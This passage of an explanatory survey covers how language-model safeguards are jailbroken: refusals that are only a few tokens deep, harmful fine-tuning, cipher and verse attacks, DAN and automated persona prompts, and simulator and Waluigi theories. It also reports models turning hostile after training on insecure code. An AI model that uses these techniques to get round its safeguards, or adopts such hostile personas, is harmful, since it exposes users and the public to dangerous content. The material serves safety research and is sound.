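Mismatched generalization also fits Yudkowsky's conjecture, since a small rule learned from plain English would leave the same ability available in Base64. Competing objectives differs because another objective can override a refusal even when that refusal covers the case. The evidence for both explanations was indirect because Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models.

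### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

More direct evidence for a small added rule came from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The researchers compared two small chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the raw models from which their developers had made them. They took a harmful answer y to a request x and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token k:

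D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_raw(· | x, y_<k) ).

Here π gives the probability of each possible next token, y_<k is the part of the answer before token k, and D_KL is zero when the two predictions are identical. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the raw model would have.

The first few words of an answer also had a large effect on whether it was harmful. The raw Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%, although nobody had trained this model to refuse. They also gave the chat models the beginning of a harmful answer, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer.

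Qi and colleagues undid the Llama chat model's refusals by training it on 100 harmful examples. After six training steps, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Such a quick reversal would be surprising if the original safety training had removed the model's ability to give harmful answers.

They attributed the shallowness to how the model is trained. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would follow a different opening, so its tendency to produce that text goes unpenalised. A rule to begin with an apology satisfies the training about as well as a rule not to help, and it is easier to learn. The reply to Armstrong's optimistic commenter raised the same difficulty, that the unwanted rule is the simpler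 one.

Qi and colleagues then trained a model on answers that start out harmful and turn into refusals. The model often resisted several common attacks better, so developers can make refusals deeper. They tested only small models, but the problem has persisted. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, intervened in models' processing and found that they often reject harmful requests without working out why the requests are harmful. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow.

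### Teaching the rule instead of the cases

A developer can give a model the rule instead of leaving it to guess the rule from examples. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described such a method for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI blamed some earlier failures on the fact that models had to infer the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples, and so learned poor boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable responses. This counts against the simplest form of Armstrong's hope, because RLHF was a very large attempt to teach general behaviour through individual cases.

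In the new method, OpenAI gives a model the relevant safety rules and records its reasoning and answers to requests. It then removes the supplied rules from the records and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. Next, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

In OpenAI's example, its model o1 receives a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. It decodes the message, detects an attempt to trick it, and refuses. This partly addresses mismatched generalization, because the model applies the rules to the decoded request. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, refused fewer harmless requests, and generalised well to unfamiliar situations.

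Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more directly in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They trained one copy of a small Llama model to answer harmful requests with plain refusals, and another to reason through the same requests before refusing. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Only the undisguised requests resembled the training data.

| Attack | Plain refusals | Reasoned refusals |
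|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without disguise | 3.5% | 0% |
| Popular jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 4% |
| Request in a cipher | 58% | 0% |
| Request rephrased in the past tense | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples, which comes close to testing Armstrong's question. When they increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000, the success rate of popular jailbreak prompts against the model trained on plain refusals rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. The larger set also contained many more examples of helpful answers, which may have made the model more compliant. With reasoned refusals, the larger set lowered the success rate of every attack in the table.

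PAIR, the attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded against the reasoning model 68% of the time. The researchers noticed that most of the successful attacks involved invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about roles, and the rate fell to 14%. The guideline covers far more than a ban on one prompt would, but it is still a patch they wrote after seeing the failures.

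Two existing defences outperformed reasoning on some of these fixed attacks, but one was the method behind Circuit Breakers, which later failed against an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues.

Other studies found limits to how far reasoning generalises. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), training a model on a small amount of safety reasoning about undisguised requests made it more resistant to three kinds of attack absent from its training. The training helped less against a varied collection of jailbreaks, and a larger dataset of the same kind gave similar results. The paper suggests that such training also needs adversarial examples.

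A model's older behaviour can also survive training in safety reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models to imitate the safety reasoning of other models. When one of these models gave an unsafe answer, its internal state tended to be closer to the original model's. Generating eight answers to each request and keeping the one least like the original model's reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. This supports Yudkowsky's conjecture that training leaves the old ability in place, at least for small models that learn by imitation.

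A model's written reasoning may also have less effect on whether it refuses than it appears to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. A simple detector could predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with up to 88% accuracy after balancing the two outcomes. The outcome rarely changed after about the first fifth of the reasoning.

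An early decision can still be right, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. But when Ri and colleagues compared the models with and without reasoning, reasoning made none of them better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Existing methods for improving safety reasoning mostly made the models refuse more requests of both kinds. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models had learned to apply a rule carefully, though the study did not test OpenAI's o1.

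*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) is a closer descendant of Armstrong's own proposal. It treats a jailbreak as a change of wording that should not change the model's response. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and trained a model to give each disguised version the refusal it already gave the plain one. They tested the model on 100 new requests in the same format, which shows whether the training works on new requests but not whether it works on new kinds of disguise.

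*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions from the Chinese forum Ruozhiba, which made them more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings. Combined with ordinary safety training, it also made them refuse harmless requests more often. According to the paper's theory, how well such training transfers depends on how much the surface changes in training overlap with those in the attack. A robot trained to spare vases of many colours could then be expected to spare a green one, but an attacker can look for a change unlike any in the training.

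## Role-play and persona attacks

In a role-play attack, a user asks a chatbot to speak as a character who would not refuse, such as a villain or an AI without rules. In a close variant, the user puts the forbidden request inside a story or game, so that the answer seems to be part of the fiction. The user can state the request plainly and change only the apparent speaker. A language model can imitate many speakers because it learned from text by many people.

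Developers can't simply forbid role-play. Novelists want convincing villains, and, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* notes, developers train some models specifically to take on roles.

### Tay and the crowd workers

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users but did not explain how it worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases after them, and that it then added the phrases to its vocabulary. The reported trick doesn't involve playing a character, so Tay is a weak precedent for how persona attacks work. It is a good precedent for who carries them out, since members of the public went after it within hours, for fun or out of malice.

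Dialogue researchers took the episode seriously. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, cited Tay and set out to make a detector of offensive language harder to fool. They asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that the detector would accept, retrained the detector on those messages, and repeated this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. This was a small version of Christiano's loop of attack and retraining, two years before Redwood's project.

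The workers swore much less once they had a detector to beat. Profanity appeared in 18% of the offensive messages they wrote without one, compared with 2.6% of those in the first round and 1.2% in the third. They turned instead to negation, figurative language and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows the background. The final detector scored 68 out of 100 on held-out messages from the three rounds, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 42. The workers found each round harder than the last.

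In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked workers to chat naturally with a bot for 14 turns while goading it into saying something unsafe. In 5,784 conversations, about 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. The workers mostly used offensive language first or asked inappropriate questions, neither of which requires the bot to adopt a persona.

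The same study came close to the idea of a persona attack. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot to speak in a chosen style, from cheerful to cruel, and measured how safe several of the styles were. But the developer set the style, and the study did not treat a user's choice of character as an attack. In January 2022, *LaMDA*, Google's paper on a dialogue model, gave workers more freedom and told them to be "as creatively provocative as possible".

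### AI Dungeon and other uses of GPT-3

Players of AI Dungeon began role-playing with language models in December 2019. In this text adventure from the Utah startup Latitude, the player types what a character does or says, and a model continues the story. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that the game gained 100,000 players in its first month and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most of its customers to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it did not require this of Latitude.

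In April 2021, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found players prompting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children, and it told the game's developer, Latitude, to act immediately. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says instead that Latitude noticed such stories itself and approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy and gave Latitude little time to comply.

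Utah Business reported that Latitude started testing a filter on 26 April without telling players. Players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". It also banned some people by mistake. Latitude's staff read private stories to check them until August, when the company gave in to protests about privacy. Some banned players had not written the offending text. The game sometimes produced such scenes unprompted because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material.

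An earlier filter, the game's optional safe mode, failed in a way that is more relevant to jailbreaks. It blocked suggestions containing certain words, but according to Wired, some players found that it improved the erotic writing because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. The model could still write about the subject without the blocked words, much as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument would predict.

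These players were not strictly jailbreaking, because their model had no trained refusals to get past. Still, the game showed that people could use fiction to get a model to write almost anything it was able to write, and that a filter had trouble separating forbidden stories from innocent ones.

In a post on the misuse of language models, written before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said its early precautions had focused on risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content. Misuse by GPT-3's users had included spam for dubious medical products and "roleplaying of racist fantasies", which had been less prominent in OpenAI's first risk assessments. The company therefore already knew that people used its models to play offensive characters. This makes Christiano's guess about what OpenAI's staff knew more plausible, although it doesn't show that they expected role-play to defeat trained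 refusals.

### Traces in alignment writing

By February 2022, some of these precedents had certainly reached people who worked on alignment. Perez and colleagues discussed the work of Xu and colleagues, as well as Tay, which they took to show that there are too many possible inputs to check by hand. A DeepMind post about their study suggested that automated red teaming might one day find failures caused by inner misalignment, in which a model acquires aims its developers did not intend. Their automated attacker's questions about being invisible were also a simple form of make-believe. In August, Anthropic explicitly reported role-play attacks.

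*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, also from February 2022, argued more generally that a model's overall performance improves predictably with scale, but its specific abilities, inputs and outputs are not predictable, which makes the consequences of releasing it hard to anticipate. This was correct, but too general to predict role-play attacks in particular.

Clear descriptions of role-play attacks in alignment writing from before 2022 are hard to find. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about models that produce harmful content if prompted carefully, which covers role-play but does not name it. Someone in alignment may well have raised the idea in a forum comment or a conversation, but the best-known arguments about adversaries from those years did not use it.

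The most likely reason is that few chatbots had a usual character who refused requests, which a role-play jailbreak could replace with one who didn't. Without such a character, a player coaxing a vile story out of a model seemed like a content moderation problem. Dinan and colleagues introduced their work in those terms, with internet trolls and hate speech.

Alignment writers also worried mostly about systems that work against the people using them, whereas AI Dungeon gave some players the story they wanted. That priority was defensible, but it gave them little reason to study how hobbyists played with GPT-3.

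### The "Do Anything Now" persona

On 4 December 2022, Willison published a game of getting crime ideas out of ChatGPT. He suggested asking what evil characters might do in a novel, or discussing an "opposites world" and what a truly good person would do there. Once the model began to respond to these prompts, he could ask for more harmful ideas.

The best-known persona, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, appeared later that month. Business Insider interviewed its originator, an electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider. He had seen other users making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, and he spent about an hour on the prompt. Know Your Meme credits the first guide, dated 15 December, to another Reddit user, so it is unclear who came first.

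According to a Washington Post report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the character blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination, said it wanted to become a real person, and gave an exact date when AI would become too intelligent for people to control. It also explained how to pull out someone's teeth as painfully as possible. Most of this was more shocking than useful. Later versions of the prompt added a game in which the character lost points for refusing.

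*Do Anything Now*, which showed how OpenAI's November 2023 model resisted these prompts, also traced how they spread. It collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks posted only one, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. Some groups on the chat service Discord asked members not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. DAN and its close variants first appear in the data on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking them.

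To measure the prompts' effect, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest families, paired each with 390 forbidden questions, and asked each combination five times, for 107,250 trials on each of six models. Many of the prompts, but not all, relied on a persona. On illegal activity, GPT-4 answered 1% of questions without a jailbreak, 54% with an average one, and 100% with the most effective one. These historical figures come from models released in March 2023.

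One failed jailbreak shows how fully a model could adopt a role. ChatGPT readily wrote political campaign emails when asked directly, but under one persona prompt it refused for a reason that came from the persona, saying that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

The study also found that most jailbreaks were similar in meaning to harmless requests for games and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. A filter that blocks role-play would therefore also block many of these harmless requests.

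### Personas written by a model

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) estimated that writing a good persona by hand took one to four hours, and they used GPT-4 to automate most of the work. They chose 43 categories of harmful content. For each category, GPT-4 wrote a question, invented five characters who would be willing to answer it, and wrote three prompts to establish each character. Three answers per prompt gave 45 answers per category, or 1,935 for each model they tested.

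| Model (2023) | Harmful answers without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.5% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.9% |

The automated process took less than ten minutes and cost under $3 per category. When a person corrected its output along the way, which took 10 to 30 minutes in all, the process obtained harmful answers to almost every question. GPT-4 also judged the answers but missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher.

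The figures are weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge than they may appear. Many of the questions were innocent, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, and the harm came from the model answering in character. The attack worked best for xenophobia (96% across the three models), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%), where the attacker only needs the model to speak as a bigot or propagandist. Shah and colleagues did obtain instructions for making drugs and bombs, but their detailed examples came from the version of the attack with human help.

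### Verse, fiction and recent models

Some of ChatGPT's first users had asked it to write forbidden answers as poems. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote the requests as poems instead. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with an explicit instruction, and tried each poem once on 25 models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all 20, GPT-5 for two and GPT-5 nano for none.

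The poems might have worked because their writers were skilled, so the researchers also had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. The table shows the share of unsafe answers by developer.

| Developer | Request in prose | Request in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
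| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% |

Many models refused harmful requests in prose but answered them when they were written in verse, which is strong evidence of mismatched generalization. The differences between developers show that the weakness is avoidable. Claude Haiku 4.5 even gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

Within some model families, the smaller models resisted the attacks better. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request behind a metaphor, which would partly explain their resistance. They did not determine whether metaphor, metre or narrative makes the attacks effective. The three models that judged the answers were also among the 25 tested, but human reviewers checked a sample and largely agreed with their judgments.

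A newer test suggests that role-play remains among the most effective fixed attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 known attacks to 264 harmful requests on eight models with public weights. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Ready-made templates and prompts that wrap the request in a structured format were also among the most effective.

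Results varied widely around that average. Unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may have detected the harm, failed to interpret the disguised request, or refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 did when asked to add 1 and 1.

The automated judge is another source of doubt. On answers that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones and missed 16% of the unsafe ones. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because they would produce a total of at least 38%, and the reported total was 18.7%. The ranking of attacks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

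Copying a famous persona from the internet worked on GPT-4 in 2023, but ready-made prompts now do much worse against the best-defended commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates were the weakest of four families of attack, succeeding in less than 3% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and less than 0.5% on Claude Fable 5. The strongest family, an automated search that adapts to the model's replies, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

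It is also hard to choose the right persona for a given model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), giving the old model Llama-2-7B a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack by 56 percentage points but had almost no effect on two others. Developers therefore can't make a model safe just by banning evil personas.

Experienced attackers now have other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from professional red-teamers and people who had submitted attacks to Anthropic for a reward. Nineteen used ciphers to hide the question and the answer. The other nine used techniques such as role-play, hidden instructions and strings of odd characters. Some of the 28 combined several methods in one prompt.

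## Language models as imitators of many characters

The simulator view attributes role-play attacks to the first stage of a language model's training, when the model learns from text by many kinds of writers. On this view, the model imitates whichever speaker the preceding text makes likely and has no fixed character of its own. The helpful assistant is only one of the speakers it can imitate.

### Agents and simulators

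Alignment writers of the 2010s mostly pictured an AI with one job rather than an imitator of many characters. A January 2023 Astral Codex Ten post listed three designs whose safety they had debated at length: an agent, which pursues a goal such as stopping global warming without further instructions; a genie, which carries out an order and waits for the next one; and an oracle, which answers questions. The writers worried mostly that designers would specify the job badly or that the system would learn a different one.

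A language model that has had only the first stage of training fits none of these. It can continue a sermon or an atheist's reply equally well. In a crime story, it writes both the detective's lines and the murderer's. Both characters have goals, but the model's training gives it no preference for which of them succeeds. The pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay *Simulators* (September 2022) gave the view its name, compared such a model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a hungry animal does without being hungry themselves.

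On the simulator view, refusing is a habit of one character the model imitates, so a jailbreaker only has to write a context in which a different character is more likely to be speaking. If the chatbot were instead an agent that aimed to refuse, the user would have to trick or overpower it. The simulator view also explains why one persona prompt made ChatGPT refuse to write campaign emails, since the new character had its own reasons for refusing.

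The view that language models imitate many characters explains less about requests written in cipher, where the model may keep speaking as the same character. Wei and colleagues' rival explanation, competing objectives, also accounts for some role-play attacks without assuming that the model contains any characters.

### An average over possible speakers

The idea has a simple mathematical form. The probability of the next word is an average over the possible speakers, weighted by how probable each speaker is given the context:

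P(next word | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(next word | speaker, context).

The sum runs over all the speakers the model can imitate. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(speaker | context) ∝ P(speaker) × P(context | speaker).

A language model gives a speaker more weight if that speaker was common to begin with, or if the context resembles text in which that speaker appears. Safety training can raise the assistant's starting weight, but the context changes the weights in every conversation.

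Suppose a chatbot can speak as only two characters, a helpful assistant and a reckless one, and the odds start at 999 to 1 for the assistant. If a user then writes sentences that are each three times as likely to appear in a text where the reckless character is speaking as in one where the assistant is, each sentence divides those odds by three.

| Sentences of context | Odds, assistant to reckless character | Probability of the reckless character |
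|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 37 to 1 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.4 to 1 | 42% |
| 7 | 1 to 2.2 | 69% |
| 10 | 1 to 59 | 98% |

The odds fall below even at the seventh sentence. Better training helps little in this example. If it raised the starting odds a thousandfold, to 999,999 to 1, it would delay the crossing by only six sentences, to the thirteenth.

The assistant's own replies also count as context. A refusal that is three times as likely to come from the assistant character as from another character cancels the effect of one of the user's sentences. This fits Willison's experience that ChatGPT became harder to trick once it had refused a blunt request.

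Some real sentences are more informative than others, and repeating one adds little evidence. The example also doesn't explain why a user's sentences should reveal anything about who will reply, since the chatbot receives them labeled as the user's. One reason is that people in stories speak differently to a butler than to a gangster, so a reader can often guess who the speaker is addressing.

### What existed before 2022

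People who experimented with GPT-3 reached much of this view early. Soon after the model's release in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. The same year, the writer Gwern Branwen published long experiments with its fiction and dialogue, treating the prompt as a way to specify what sort of text the model should imitate. In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell recommended invoking a suitable character or situation to get better answers, instead of just listing examples of the task.

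In December 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made a chatbot almost entirely this way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Askell's team gave a raw language model fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, followed by the user's request. The most probable continuation was another helpful reply. Anthropic's crowd workers later attacked a model prompted with this method.

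All of this work predates 2022, and it contains most of what someone would have needed to predict role-play attacks. If fourteen conversations can make a model act as a helpful assistant, other text can presumably make it act as a different character. But these writers were mainly trying to get good work out of a model that rarely refused. They did not ask whether a model trained to refuse could still be prompted to play the other characters.

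Janus's essay, from the middle period, developed the view much further. Janus acknowledged that years of alignment theory had largely failed to anticipate this kind of system, but left for later the question that matters most for jailbreaks, which is how RLHF would change a simulator. Jacob Andreas's paper on language models as models of agents appeared in December 2022, though he presumably wrote it before ChatGPT's release. He argued that models infer the beliefs and aims of a text's author and use them to predict what comes next. In 2023, when DAN was already famous, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-players.

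Alignment writing before 2022 deserves substantial credit for recognizing that language models can imitate many characters, but little for anticipating that users would exploit this to jailbreak chatbots. Most of the credit belongs to people who spent their time using GPT-3, and much less to theorists of agents and oracles.

### The Waluigi conjecture

In March 2023, Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, proposed that training a model to have a good trait makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo called the intended character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, and gave three reasons to expect them together:

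- **Rules suggest rule-breaking.** A forum that bans a topic has probably had trouble with people discussing it. A model trained on such text may learn to associate a rule with violations of it.
- **Opposites are cheap to describe.** It takes a lot of information to specify what politeness or honesty is. Once the model has a polite, honest character, reversing the traits takes very little more.
- **Stories need antagonists.** A reader who meets two kind people who love dogs can guess that someone cruel to dogs will turn up.

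Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot tends to fall into the bad character and stay there. A villain can pretend to be polite, so polite behaviour never completely rules one out, but a single declaration of rebellion almost certainly rules out a polite character, who would not suddenly make one. As evidence, Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes turned hostile during conversations in early 2023, and said it was never seen to turn friendly again.

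Commenters found a mistake in the mathematics. Suppose that a luigi always outputs A, a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and each character starts at 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. After ten of them, the probability of the waluigi is 1 in 1,025. The chance that a B ever appears never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because half of the time the character is a luigi.

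Others replied that a model's output depends on only a limited amount of text. If each output were based on only the last ten, the waluigi's probability would never fall below 1 in 1,025. Each output would have at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B, so a B would eventually appear. Nardo accepted the correction and withdrew the claim that the change was inevitable, adding that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

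The reply is valid, but it matters less as models' memories grow. With a memory of 100 outputs instead of ten, the lower limit in this example is about 1 in 10^30, which makes the change too unlikely for anyone to observe. The argument also assumes that the model weighs the evidence in its memory almost perfectly.

Nardo argued that RLHF can't remove a character who pretends to be good, because the pretence earns high ratings. One commenter agreed that such a character might survive but asked why RLHF would strengthen it. If it behaves exactly like the good character during training, both receive the same ratings, so training favours neither. This is a good objection to the claim that RLHF makes the problem worse, but it leaves open whether RLHF helps.

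Jailbreakers did produce characters that looked like ChatGPT's opposite, and Nardo called DAN the chatbot's perfect waluigi. However, DAN's author wanted a neutral character. When users ask for a rebel, getting one is weak evidence that training made rebels easier to find. To test the conjecture, a researcher would have to compare how easily the same character appears before and after training.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

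Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the simulator view into a theorem a month later. They grouped all the possible speakers into two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P_bad + (1 − α) P_good.

Here α is the share of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. They scored each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem needs three assumptions:

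- The bad component has some share, so α is greater than zero.
- It behaves badly on average after every possible prompt.
- Its text stays distinguishable from the good component's, however long the text gets. A number β measures this. It is a lower limit on the average logarithm of how much likelier each new sentence from the bad component is under that component than under the good one.

If these hold, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of the bad component's worst guaranteed level, or below it. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

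(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

In the two-speaker example, α is 0.001 and β is log 3. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives 9.6, so ten sentences are enough. The result depends on the bad component's share only through its logarithm, which is why the thousandfold improvement made so little difference.

Three further theorems cover common defences. Protective text placed before the conversation lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the text's length. In a conversation, the model's good replies counteract the attacker's text, so the attacker has to write more in total. Sampling n replies and keeping the best adds (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt. With 16 replies, the number in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the prompt in the example would need about two and a half more sentences.

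Wolf and colleagues also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a small chat model from Meta. Nobody can isolate the bad component of a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with text from the copy. The original began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, close to what they had estimated from the theory, and a standard protective text delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were mild, such as being disagreeable or expressing anti-immigration views, so the test shows little about how a model would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

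The estimates show how a prompt can overcome strong training, because the length it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Possible values of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30, so the odds against the bad component started at tens of millions to one or higher. But β was between 5 and 20, and even at the low end each sentence multiplied the odds in the component's favor by about 150.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the raw model than in the one trained with RLHF. This suggests that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to elicit with the right text. The result is the closest thing to quantitative support for the Waluigi conjecture, but it comes from only two behaviours in one family of models, and they left this interpretation as a conjecture.

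The theorem is correct given its assumptions, but its conclusion depends heavily on them. Any language model gives some tiny probability to any text, but that alone doesn't mean it contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt and always remains distinguishable from the rest. In the comments on the Waluigi post, Nardo raised the related problem that the same model can be divided into speakers in many ways. Without a reason to prefer one division, the theory risks being arbitrary or trivial.

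The theorem is also about whether a bad prompt exists and how long it must be, and Christiano had argued in 2016 that the difficulty of finding one matters more. Wolf and colleagues could sample prompts from a badly behaved copy of the model, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the answer, either. It is a strong argument against relying on prompts and RLHF alone, but it does not rule out a company making jailbreaks impractical.

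### One character or many

Many people who accept the simulator view for raw models doubt that it applies to finished chatbots. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, regardless of what an internet author would have written next. After enough RLHF, the model may have one stable character, with the others gone or very hard to elicit. One critic of the Waluigi post similarly argued that Bing's chatbot might have misbehaved because it had received too little RLHF.

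If that view is right, heavier training should make characters harder to swap, and jailbreaks should work mainly by other means. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without characters to imitate. Programs have learned to play chess at a superhuman level starting from randomly initialized networks and without copying human games.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic defend a position between the two. In their persona selection model, the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, while the others remain available. Someone who understands the Assistant's personality can therefore predict most of what the chatbot does, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

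Part of the evidence for the view that language models imitate characters comes from side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This mostly did not happen when the training requests asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but sabotaging someone's program suggests a malicious character, while following a request for a flawed example does not.

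Chatbots also sometimes describe themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's training seems unlikely to have rewarded this, but the mistake is understandable for a system that builds its assistant out of human characters.

Some of their evidence counts against treating a finished chatbot as a pure simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether the Assistant's task would be an easy probability problem (heads) or helping to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model had to continue the user's words rather than speak as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances.

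Later training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's preferences carry over to other speakers. This carryover helps safety, because a character that inherits the Assistant's aversion to poisoning people is less useful to a jailbreaker. It also means the two-speaker calculation exaggerates how independent the characters are.

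Attacks that use strings of apparently random characters are harder to reconcile with the theory. Its proponents doubt that such a string makes the Assistant seem more willing to help. They propose that it exploits a bug, so the language model still simulates the Assistant but does it badly. This may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because almost any uncharacteristic behaviour could count as a bug.

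In "the void" (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist traces the assistant's character to the prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021, when no such assistant existed for a model to imitate. The essay argues that developers specified how the assistant should answer but said little about who it was, so the model had to fill in the rest. If so, a jailbreaker who supplies a vivid personality is competing with a rather thin one. The essay interprets the assistant's history and does not measure how firmly any model holds to the role.

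### Measuring the assistant's character

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test some of these claims by examining models' internal activity. At each step of processing text, this activity is a long list of numbers, and a character trait may correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find such a direction, called a persona vector. Researchers average the model's activity over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

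Runjin Chen and colleagues found persona vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues point out that further training, instructions and examples in the conversation can all move a model along these vectors. This supports the idea that training and prompting both work partly by selecting a character.

For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, using five different instructions for each character. They averaged the models' internal activity for each character and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

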